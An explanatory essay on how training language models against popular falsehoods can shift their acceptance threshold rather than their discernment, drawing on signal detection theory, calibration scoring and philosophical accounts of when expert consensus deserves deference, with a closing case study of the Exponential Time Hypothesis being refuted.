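# Rejecting popular falsehoods without rejecting sound consensus: truthfulness, deference and calibration in language models

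## What does it mean to correct a popular falsehood too far?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text written by people, which contains mistakes as well as knowledge. Many people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, which is true, and that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which is false. A model trained on enough human text will encounter both beliefs many times, and its developers want it to reject only the false one. Researchers who study truthfulness in AI ask whether training against popular falsehoods has that effect, or whether it also makes a model less likely to affirm popular beliefs that are true.

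Overcorrection is any change meant to reduce belief in false claims that also reduces belief in true ones. Contrarianism is a narrower term for the habit of treating the fact that a claim is widely or officially held as a reason to doubt it. A contrarian would rightly doubt that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but would also doubt that smoking causes cancer. If developers trained a model only on examples of popular falsehoods, they would reward contrarianism as much as weighing the medical evidence for each claim, because both would lead the model to reject every example.

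Developers build these models in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues, which makes it good at producing what people tend to write, true or not. For example, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 repeated the myth about knuckles. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. According to *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), the model first learns to imitate example dialogues, and developers then optimize it for human or AI preferences, for instance by teaching it to prefer the better of two answers. Corrections of popular falsehoods can enter at either step of post-training, as dialogues in which the assistant debunks a myth or as a preference for the answer that debunks it.

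Since a claim can be popular or unpopular, and true or false, there are four kinds to keep track of:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Popular** | Smoking causes lung cancer. | Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. |
| **Unpopular** | In a random group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. | The Earth is flat. |

The birthday claim follows from simple probability, but few people would believe it on first hearing it. Someone who always doubted popular claims and believed unpopular ones would be right about knuckles and birthdays but wrong about smoking and the shape of the Earth. "Popular" here means only that many people believe the claim. Whether agreement among competent people should carry extra weight is a separate question.

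### Discernment and threshold

Someone can reject many falsehoods because they are good at spotting them, or because they reject many claims, whether true or false. Psychologists separate these two explanations with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception, such as whether a listener can detect a faint tone.

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each claim on a list according to how well supported it seems. True claims seem better supported than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap because some falsehoods sound plausible and some truths sound odd. Discernment is the distance between the two groups. The threshold is how much support the judge requires before accepting any claim, true or false.

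Nobody can observe the judge's sense of support directly, but two observable numbers are enough to estimate both quantities. Let $H$ be the share of true claims that the judge accepts and $F$ the share of false claims that the judge accepts. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(0.50)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to read the results. Discernment, $d'$, is the distance between the centers of the two groups in standard deviations, and it is 0 when the judge cannot tell them apart. The threshold, $c$, is how far the cut-off is from the neutral point where the two curves cross. It is positive when the judge leans toward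 rejecting and negative when the judge leans toward accepting.

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, give an example of a threshold changing while discernment stays the same. Higham had taught in Canada, where undergraduate essays average about 70%, and then moved to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. Higham re-marked the first batch of British essays, aiming for an average of about 62%. The marks changed, but the same essays still seemed good or poor.

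### A threshold that moves while discernment stands still

In an invented example, a model accepts 90% of true popular claims and 40% of false ones before training against popular falsehoods, and 70% and 16% afterwards. Its discernment was 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5, and is now 0.52 + 0.99, which is also about 1.5. Its threshold has risen from −0.51 to +0.24. The training has made the model accept fewer claims, both true and false, without making it better at telling them apart.

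The last column of the table adds a different model, also invented, whose discernment did improve.

| | Before training | After: stricter threshold | After: better discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted ($H$) | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| False claims accepted ($F$) | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| Discernment ($d'$) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Threshold ($c$) | −0.51 | +0.24 | −0.14 |
| Score on a test of false claims only | 60% | 84% | 84% |
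| Accuracy when 80% of claims are true | 84% | 73% | 89% |

On a test made only of false claims, both trained models score 84%, up from 60%, and no amount of further testing of that kind would distinguish them. They differ greatly on a more ordinary mix of popular claims, 80% of which are true. Out of 100 such claims, the model with the stricter threshold rejects about five more falsehoods than it did before training, but also 16 more truths.

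How much harm this does depends on what share of the claims are true. If only half were true, the stricter model would score slightly higher than before, at 77% against 75%. The break-even point is at about 55% true. So a higher threshold is not a fault in itself, and it would be an improvement on a subject where most of what people repeat is false. The 80% is an assumption, though generally a reasonable one. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* that people tend to have a low threshold overall, and link this to the fact that most information they encounter is true.

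The extreme case is a model that rejects everything. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of whether models can check claims about where a photograph was taken, points out that a model which always answers "no" gets every false item right without being able to tell true from false. Research on people has run into the same problem. Higham and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched a video about a manipulative technique and then had to identify that technique in a statement. They did better than people who had not seen the video, but every statement in the test was manipulative, so the experiment could not show whether they would also have found manipulation where there was none. Such overcorrection can occur. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that a game designed to teach people to spot fake news mostly made them more inclined to reject headlines, including true ones.

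Adding true claims to the test solves most of the problem, but the choice of measure still matters. Many researchers ask for ratings on a scale and subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. Higham and colleagues calculated how this difference changes on a seven-point scale when discernment stays fixed and only the cut-offs move. With stricter cut-offs it rose from 0.997 to 1.184, which a researcher could easily mistake for an improvement. They recommend the area under the ROC curve, which barely moved in the same calculation. This area is roughly the chance that a judge would rate a random true claim above a random false one. The formula for $d'$ assumes that support for true claims and support for false claims follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width part "particularly suspect". Where the assumption fails, $d'$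 can change when only the threshold has moved, so small differences in $d'$ should be interpreted with some caution.

A stricter threshold doesn't by itself show that a model is contrarian, because the model may have become harder to convince about everything, not just popular claims. To distinguish the two, a test needs both popular and unpopular claims, with $c$ calculated separately for each. Hubeny and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure political bias. They asked Democrats and Republicans in the United States to judge true and false headlines, then took the difference between $c$ for headlines that suited a participant's politics and $c$ for headlines that did not. If a model's $c$ rises by the same amount for popular and unpopular claims, the model has become more sceptical in general. If it rises for popular claims but stays the same or falls for unpopular ones, the model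 is treating popularity as evidence against a claim.

Laubrock compared six models before and after post-training and found that it can change discernment, not just the threshold, in either direction. Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the models' answers by 0.34 on average when they judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. It helped when they judged whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Simple classifiers could tell almost perfectly from every model's internal activity whether a statement was true, but several models did not use this information in their answers until post-training. Lighter interventions may change discernment less. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the same formulas to refusals of unsafe requests, and reports that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model,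 shift the threshold more than they change discernment.

### Calibration

So far every answer has been a yes or a no, but a model can also attach a confidence level to each answer. It is calibrated if those levels match how often its answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The Brier score is a common measure of the quality of such probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. Lower is better. Take five claims, four of them true:

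- A model that gives each claim 80% has a squared gap of 0.04 on each true claim and 0.64 on the false one, for an average of 0.16.
- A model that gives each claim 100% scores 0.20, and so does a model that gives each claim 60%. Here too much certainty and too much caution cost the same.
- A model that gives the true claims 95% and the false one 20% scores 0.01.

The model that says 80% every time is perfectly calibrated on these claims, but it can't tell the true ones from the false ones. Calibration alone is therefore a weak requirement. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made a similar point with ten weather forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. A forecaster who said "30% chance of rain" every time would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19 (lower is better). Brier added the squared errors for rain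 and for no rain, so these figures are twice what the modern formula gives. Brier wrote that a forecaster who claimed certainty without the skill to support it was "fooling nobody but himself", and wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed.

### Three failures that look alike

A model can doubt a true popular claim so much that it judges the claim false. For example, it might tell a user that smoking probably does not cause lung cancer, or that the link is a story spread by health authorities. This failure, which occurs in the worked example, lowers $H$ on popular truths.

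Hedging on a settled question is milder and harder to detect. A model asked about smoking might answer that the evidence is mixed but on balance points to a link. It would still say yes if forced to choose, so $H$, $F$ and everything calculated from them don't show the error, which is that its confidence is too low. If it gives a 60% chance to a true claim whose probability on the evidence is at least 99%, the squared gap between its probability and the truth is 0.16, when it could have been nearly zero. The line between hedging and doubting is admittedly thin. A yes-or-no test scores 51% and 49% as opposite answers, but it scores 51% and 99% the same.

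Overconfidence on a contested question is a separate problem. A contested question is one on which well-informed people still disagree after seeing the available evidence, such as how many jobs a moderate rise in the minimum wage would eliminate. A model that gives one answer with 95% confidence is overconfident, whether or not that answer is popular, and even if it later turns out to be correct. There is no answer key yet, so we cannot calculate $H$, $F$ or a Brier score. The best available comparison is with the spread of opinion among people who know the studies.

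Fixing one of these failures may cause another. Suppose that developers see a model being too sure of itself about the minimum wage and train it to say more often that experts disagree. If the model cannot tell contested questions from settled ones, it will start to say this about smoking too. If they instead train it to speak plainly, it will give firm answers about the minimum wage as well as about smoking. Both kinds of training shift the threshold at which the model calls a question open, without teaching it to tell which questions are open.

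## When does a consensus deserve deference?

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study on it. They believe it because doctors do, which is a good reason. Philosophers call this deference, which means giving weight to a claim because of who holds it, in addition to any weight you give the arguments you can assess yourself. A consensus deserves deference when it is legitimate, meaning that competent people agree and their agreement is best explained by their having good evidence. Popular opinion alone doesn't meet this standard, since many people also believe the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

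An outsider can see that experts agree, but usually can't judge the evidence that led them to agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and who has no opinion on the subject worth relying on. The novice could draw on five sources of evidence:

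- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other expert
- whether further experts side with one or the other
- what other experts think of these two, including any degrees and accreditations they have awarded them
- signs that one of the two has an interest or a bias
- how often each has been right before

Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments because they can't check many of the premises. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even though a novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct. Goldman warns that speed and polish are weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

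Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. So knowing who paid for a study can help a novice judge it. It is much harder to notice a bias that runs through a whole field, for example because everyone in it competes for the same funding by overstating results, and consulting more people from that field won't help. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and concludes that we cannot justify trusting experts on the ground that they are free of those biases. This is a good reason not to assume that experts are unbiased, but they can share all of a novice's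 biases and still know far more about their subject.

Goldman thinks that past performance may be the best evidence of the five. This seems circular, since a novice who can't answer questions in the field can't mark an expert's answers either. Goldman answers that a question can become easier with time. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If an expert keeps making predictions that later turn out true, a novice can infer that the expert knows something about the field. This helps most in fields where predictions are eventually tested, such as astronomy and weather forecasting, and least where nobody ever finds out who was right.

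All of these checks take some knowledge to apply. For instance, someone who can't tell a respected journal from an imitation will misread credentials. So Goldman's list gives novices some grounds for trust but doesn't guarantee that they will trust the right people.

### What a second believer adds

Goldman shows that a second expert who agrees with the first may add no further evidence, so the side with more experts does not always deserve deference.

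The argument uses likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Let $T$ mean that the claim is true, $A$ that the first expert believes it and $B$ that the second expert does. By the rules of probability,

$$\frac{P(A, B \mid T)}{P(A, B \mid \neg T)} = \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, T)}{P(B \mid A, \neg T)}.$$

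The last fraction measures what the second expert adds, by comparing how likely the second expert is to agree with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong. If those chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence.

Suppose the first expert would believe the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, which gives a ratio of 4. The table shows what each of four possible second experts would add. The percentages are invented.

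| Second expert | Agrees with the first if the claim is true | Agrees with the first if it is false | Contribution | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes whatever the first one does | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| Follows the first one at random, 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Checks the first one's reasoning and catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6 |
| Works separately and is equally good | 80% | 20% | 4 | 16 |

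Goldman's example of a blind follower is a guru's disciple. A thousand disciples are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they believe all the same things, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. Rumors work the same way. A second expert can add evidence without running a separate experiment, for example by checking the first expert's reasoning, as long as the second would sometimes have noticed if the first had gone wrong.

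The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we could treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise, which would make it legitimate by default to count how many experts hold a view. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He also assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do on theirs, so he thinks novices would be wrong to side with the creationists even if they were more numerous.

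### How many judges are there really?

When judges are independent, numbers help a great deal. Suppose that eleven people each answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their errors have nothing to do with each other. The majority is right whenever six or more of them are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.92.$$

If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. With three such judges the figure is 78%, and with 101 the majority is almost never wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this effect in the eighteenth century, and it is one of the best reasons for respecting a broad consensus.

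Adding judges can also make the majority less reliable. If a misconception is so tempting that each judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority of eleven judges is wrong 92% of the time. This is how nearly everyone can come to believe a popular falsehood.

Real judges also share teachers, textbooks and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. To see how much this matters, suppose that $n$ people each estimate a quantity, such as the size of a drug's effect, and that we average their estimates. Let each person's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average is

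$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

For independent people $r$ is 0 and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent people who would do as well as the actual group:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent judges is 100 divided by 30.7, or about 3.3. A thousand judges would hardly do better, because the number can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation. Reducing the correlation helps far more than adding people. At a correlation of 0.05, the same 100 judges are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. The formula applies strictly to averages of numerical estimates and only roughly to majority votes. It also does not cover a bias that shifts every estimate by the same amount, which averaging cannot remove. Still, it shows that a long list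 of signatures may be little better than a few independent opinions. The same caution applies to polling several language models trained on much the same text.

### Signs that a consensus rests on knowledge

People can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller mentions researchers who agree because they share an enemy or a bias. He argues that we should take a consensus as a sign of knowledge when knowledge best explains it, and gives three conditions under which it probably does.

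One of Miller's conditions is *social calibration*, meaning that the people who agree use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their words. If two toxicologists both call a chemical "safe", but one means harmless at any dose and the other means harmless at the doses people meet, they haven't agreed on much. Miller also asks for *apparent consilience of evidence*, meaning that different lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion. The third condition is *social diversity*. Members of the group should differ in background, nationality, employer and so on, which makes a shared interest or prejudice a less likely explanation for their agreement.

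The consensus on smoking and lung cancer meets all of these criteria well. Researchers compared cancer patients with other patients, followed smoking and non-smoking doctors for decades, and produced tumors in animals with tobacco tar. They worked in many countries under governments with different interests, including some that earned a lot of money from tobacco taxes. One flawed method or funding source could not easily have produced all those results.

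Calibration and diversity are in tension because people who share standards also share any errors in those standards, which raises the correlation $r$ in the calculation above. Miller's diversity condition is a way to keep $r$ low while the experts still share standards.

Miller's conditions take some work to check. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers criteria that an ordinary citizen with internet access could apply to the individual scientists. They concern expertise, honesty and what Anderson calls epistemic responsibility:

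- Expertise comes in degrees. A scientist from another field ranks above a layperson, and someone who does research in the field itself ranks higher still, with its recognized leaders at the top.
- Reasons to doubt someone's honesty include conflicts of interest, earlier fraud, cherry-picked data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
- Irresponsible scientists avoid peer review, or go on repeating a claim after others have refuted it without answering the refutation.

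The citizen then checks whether the people who pass these tests agree, and can use surveys of the literature and statements by scientific bodies to do so. Anderson found the criteria easy to apply to human-caused global warming, but that was because nearly all the leading researchers agreed. Where qualified and honest people are split, a citizen using the criteria would learn that the question is open, but not who is right.

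### Does an expert's view replace your own reasons?

Suppose the novice has found a good expert. Philosophers disagree about what to do next with any reasons the novice already had.

Linda Zagzebski argues in the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that an expert's view should replace our own reasons for or against a belief. Philosophers call this preemption, an idea that comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops because the light is red, without weighing the hurry against the risk of a fine. The driver still has those other reasons but sets them aside. Zagzebski thinks we may treat someone as an authority in this way if we judge, as conscientiously as we can, that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than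 by working it out ourselves.

The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses, a patient is right about 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree 42% of the time, and the doctor will be right in 86% of those disagreements. A patient who always defers is right 90% of the time, while one who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements is right only 75% of the time. Raz concluded that people reach the authority's level of accuracy only if they let its judgment preempt their own altogether.

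Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats settle on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only about 62% of the time. Zagzebski takes this as a warning against trying to be clever when a simple rule does better.

Jennifer Lackey defends the rival total-evidence view, on which an expert's word is very strong evidence that we add to whatever else we know. She points out that the track-record argument does not require anyone to set other reasons aside. Someone who gives the doctor's opinion so much weight that it always outweighs their other evidence will do exactly as well as someone who lets it replace that evidence. A patient can do better than both by following the doctor except when they know the doctor is wrong. The patient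 in the example above did badly because they overrode the doctor blindly, but one who overrides only after finding that the doctor has misread the name on the file will beat 90%.

Lackey also objects that if two authorities contradict each other, a person who can't weigh one opinion against the other has no way to choose. She adds that someone who has set all other evidence aside for years will have little to fall back on if the authority turns out to be a fraud. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) lists Arnon Keren, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann among the other defenders of preemption, and Trent Dougherty, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy among those who favor total evidence.

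There is still a serious practical case for preemption. Lackey presents it fairly, using the example of someone who knows they are bad at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If this person weighs the colleague's opinion against their own impressions, the prejudice that distorted those impressions may also distort the weighing. Always deferring to the colleague would avoid this.

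Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisors. In a trial, experts testify for both sides, and the jurors decide without being told to believe any expert unquestioningly. Good advisors can also explain their advice. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a trusted colleague said so in passing. The diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks it was improper for the oncologist to state it flatly without being able to answer any questions about it.

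This model has a weakness where experts disagree. Lackey suggests that a novice who can't tell which expert is more reliable can at least tell which one explains things more clearly and listens better. That is true, but clarity and patience are close to the polish that Goldman warned about, and a homeopath may show more of both than an oncologist.

### When the expert says something absurd

Zagzebski considers a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, which is more than one a second. Both sides agree that nobody should follow the prescription, but they disagree about why.

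On the total-evidence view, the doctor's word counts for a lot, but everything you know about pills and bodies counts for much more, so you conclude that the doctor misspoke or is unwell. On Zagzebski's view, you first stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because you trust your belief that nobody should take so many pills more than your judgment that this doctor is a good guide to your health. The doctor's word then no longer preempts your own reasons.

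Lackey replies that this concedes the point. Noticing that the advice is outrageous means comparing it with background knowledge, which you were supposed to have set aside. Lackey also worries about people who fail to notice. A member of a closed religious community may hear from a pastor that women are morally inferior to men, and still regard the pastor as an authority because everyone nearby does. On Zagzebski's view, it would then be rational to believe the pastor.

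A defender of preemption could answer that everything you know is relevant when you decide whom to treat as an authority, but not when you then decide what to believe. That seems a reasonable description of how people use a doctor. But the pills can change your choice of authority only if that choice stays open, so your background knowledge stays relevant throughout, and the total-evidence view explains the pills example better.

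Judging claims by whether they sound absurd requires care, because true claims can sound absurd too. For example, in a group of 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday. A novice who rejected every absurd-sounding claim would wrongly reject the statistician's. A sense of absurdity deserves more weight when the claim is about swallowing things, which everyone has long experience of, than when it depends on the number of possible pairs in a group, which hardly anyone has good intuitions about (there are 253 among 23 people). Before overruling an expert because a claim sounds ridiculous, it is worth asking how often that reaction has been right on that kind of question.

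Lange turns the total-evidence view into a rule for deciding when to trust an AI system that outperforms people in some field. The user defers by default, but holds back if the question is outside the field where the system has proved itself, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if the user has a relevant reason that the system has plausibly not considered. These conditions would work for a doctor too, but Lange argues that they matter more with AI because it gives fewer signs of failure, such as hesitation or self-doubt, so users may think it is infallible. A model could apply the same four tests to the human experts it consults, and developers who write rules about how their models should treat official positions have to answer much the same questions.

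### How modest should one be?

People who accept the total-evidence view can still disagree about how much one's own evidence is worth. *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, a 2017 essay by Gregory Lewis on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it is worth very little. Lewis recommends that we adopt the view experts generally hold on any given issue, instead of the one we personally like.

The argument starts with two equally informed and clever people who disagree. Each has the same grounds for thinking that the other made the mistake, so neither should favor a view merely because it is their own. There is even less reason to do so if the other person knows more, and if hundreds of such people disagree with someone, that person's own opinion should carry very little weight. Feeling sure doesn't justify favoring one's own view, because the people on the other side feel sure too.

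One worry is that if everyone followed this advice, the experts would all become like the guru's disciples, with no independent opinions left to form a consensus from. Lewis's answer is to distinguish how things look to me on the arguments from what I believe once I take everyone else's views into account. People can keep reporting and debating the first while acting on the second. That seems right, and it implies that a survey of experts is more useful when it collects their own assessments of the evidence than when it collects their impressions of what the field thinks.

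A harder problem is deciding who the experts are. Homeopaths nearly all agree that homeopathy works, and they have spent more time on it than anyone else. To exclude them, a modest person needs a reason to think they are not competent, and the obvious reason is that their theory conflicts with chemistry. But that is an argument about the subject itself, which a modest person is not supposed to rely on. Lewis could reply that chemists and doctors are experts too, and that they would outvote the homeopaths in a wider poll. Somebody still has to decide how wide the poll should be. Modesty is useful even so, because deciding whose opinions to count is easier than deciding the original question.

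Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He claims that institutions fail in ways that an outsider can sometimes predict from the institutions' incentives. They may go wrong because the people who make the decisions don't suffer the consequences of bad ones, because those who know better can't prove it to those who decide, or because everyone is stuck in an arrangement that nobody can leave on their own. For example, a scientist who ran an unfashionable study might lose a grant, and a funder who paid for it might lose respect, so the study doesn't happen even if everybody would like to see the result.

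Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. Several economists he had been reading thought the bank had for years created too little money, and its governors had no personal stake in getting policy right. A modest person would have assumed that the central bank of a rich country knew better than a blogger. Japan changed course in 2013, and Yudkowsky describes the growth that followed as a vindication.

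This kind of reasoning gives only weak evidence that a particular consensus is false, because almost every institution has some bad incentives, including those that are right. A smoker could say, with some truth, that health authorities get larger budgets by frightening people. Yudkowsky's example is also less bold than it sounds. The blogger was siding with some economists against a committee, and a government institution had failed to act on an idea that experts already had. Goldman's novice, choosing between two groups of experts, could have reached the same conclusion by looking at their incentives.

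If bad incentives make an institution fail predictably, that is a good reason to doubt that it is acting on the best available knowledge. It is a weaker reason to doubt what a whole field believes, unless those incentives explain why people with different employers in different countries would all make the same mistake.

### Putting numbers on a disagreement

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how good an argument has to be before it should overturn a consensus. Suppose that consensuses of a certain kind turn out right 95% of the time. Before you look at any arguments, the odds in favor of such a consensus are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. You then find an argument against it, and you judge that you would be five times as likely to come across an argument this good if the consensus were wrong as you would be if it were right. To update, divide the odds by five:

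$$\frac{19}{1} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{3.8}{1}, \qquad \frac{3.8}{3.8 + 1} \approx 0.79.$$

An argument that would have been convincing on its own has only lowered the probability that the consensus is right from 95% to about 79%. The objection is worth taking seriously and perhaps looking into further, but it is still more reasonable to side with the experts.

The table gives the chance that the consensus is right for other starting points and for stronger arguments.

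| How often such consensuses are right | 5-to-1 argument against | 20-to-1 argument against | 100-to-1 argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 79% | 49% | 16% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% | 50% |

Lewis and Yudkowsky could both accept this table, since they mostly disagree about which row and column we are usually in. Lewis thinks expert consensuses are very reliable and our own arguments are weaker than they feel. Yudkowsky thinks we can sometimes tell that a particular institution belongs in the top row.

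People are likely to overestimate the strength of an argument that reaches them through the internet. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a blog essay by a former enthusiast, points out that contrarian views spread because they are interesting. A clever book arguing that education is useless finds many readers, while a literature review concluding that education works finds almost none. The writer reports looking into contrarian views on sleep, medicine, mental illness and other subjects, and finding each time that the arguments failed.

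Suppose writers will produce an argument this persuasive against 90% of false consensuses, but also against 60% of true ones, because there is an audience for it. The argument then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 1 against the consensus, which is still about 93% likely to be true. The argument is also weaker evidence if the experts have known about it for years and still disagree, since they may well have an answer. Lange's condition therefore requires a reason that the expert has plausibly not considered.

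A commenter on the essay noticed a selection effect in the other direction. When contrarians are right and argue well, they convince people, and their view stops being contrarian. For example, many people now accept that small psychology studies are often unreliable, so that view is no longer counted as a win for contrarians. An accurate count of how often consensuses are right would have to include those that have since been abandoned.

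The 95% is the hardest number to obtain. It depends on which consensuses we count as the same kind, and a figure for "things that scientists agree on" would mix the age of the Earth with last year's dietary advice. It also depends on exactly what the experts agreed to.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which most of the relevant experts seem to have believed. ETH concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables, or their opposites, and is met if at least one of the three holds. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about $2^n$ steps, and there are faster methods. ETH was the conjecture that, for some fixed number $c$ above zero, no method can be faster than $2^{cn}$,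 so each extra variable would in the long run multiply the work by at least some constant factor greater than one.

Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on a blog that Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, both complexity theorists, write together. OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

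where $m$ is the number of conditions, along with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Anthropic followed with its own paper, and two researchers soon posted simpler proofs. The exponent is $n$ times a fraction that shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for every fixed $c$. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant that the notation hides, the fraction is still about 0.97 at a million variables. ETH was false, but the new algorithm's advantage appears only on enormous puzzles.

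Experts believed ETH fairly firmly, but few precise figures exist. Gasarch's post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a note, written about two years earlier, that describes ETH as "widely believed". Fortnow was more guarded about a group of strong assumptions that included a stricter version of ETH. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that "we can't be completely confident" in them, but thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon.

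Another theorist, Ryan Williams, gave ETH about a 70% chance of being true in *Some Estimated Likelihoods For Computational Complexity* (2018). Part of the doubt came from the possibility that P = NP, to which Williams gave 20%, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity (2018). If P = NP, computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can check quickly, including 3-SAT, so ETH would be false. Fortnow called the 20% "nearly 20% too high", but someone can be almost certain that P ≠ NP and still have real doubts about ETH, which is a much stronger claim.

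Gasarch's old note is useful because it sets out the reasons for the belief. Many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm, which Gasarch said was worth noting but was "not mathematical evidence". Gasarch found another argument for P ≠ NP more compelling: a fast algorithm for the general version of 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP at once. Gasarch wished for a similar argument for ETH but had only personal opinion.

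This consensus was weak by Miller's criteria. Complexity theorists shared standards and definitions, but there was little consilience, because most of the evidence consisted of failures to find an algorithm. The failures were also correlated, because theorists learn the same techniques from the same papers. If one overlooks an idea, the others are likely to as well. A thousand highly correlated failures may therefore provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

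Belief in ETH also differed from the belief that smoking causes cancer in that complexity theorists used ETH as a working assumption. They proved theorems of the form "if ETH is true, then this other problem is hard" because nobody knew how to prove each problem's hardness from scratch. An abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* notes that ETH and its stricter version have many consequences whether they are true or false. A researcher can build on such an assumption for twenty years without being sure of it. The number of papers that rely on ETH shows how useful it is, and a reader who counts them as votes for its truth will overestimate the field's confidence.

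Theorists can reasonably believe some claims they can't prove, because evidence short of proof still counts. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warned that "there can be such a thing as too much skepticism in science", and agreed with Scott Aaronson that other sciences would already have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature. P ≠ NP remains unproved and unrefuted, and the new algorithm does not come close to settling it. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

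Gasarch counted four favorite assumptions in the 2026 post. AI had just refuted three of them, including ETH, and the fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, had turned out to be true. One in four is far below 95%, but four related conjectures picked out after a bad month for such conjectures are a poor basis for a general estimate. Two of the refutations were also extremely narrow. For example, theorists had conjectured that 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, takes roughly $n^2$ time, and Anthropic found an algorithm that takes $n^{1.9992}$. The difference would hardly affect a practical estimate based on the conjecture.

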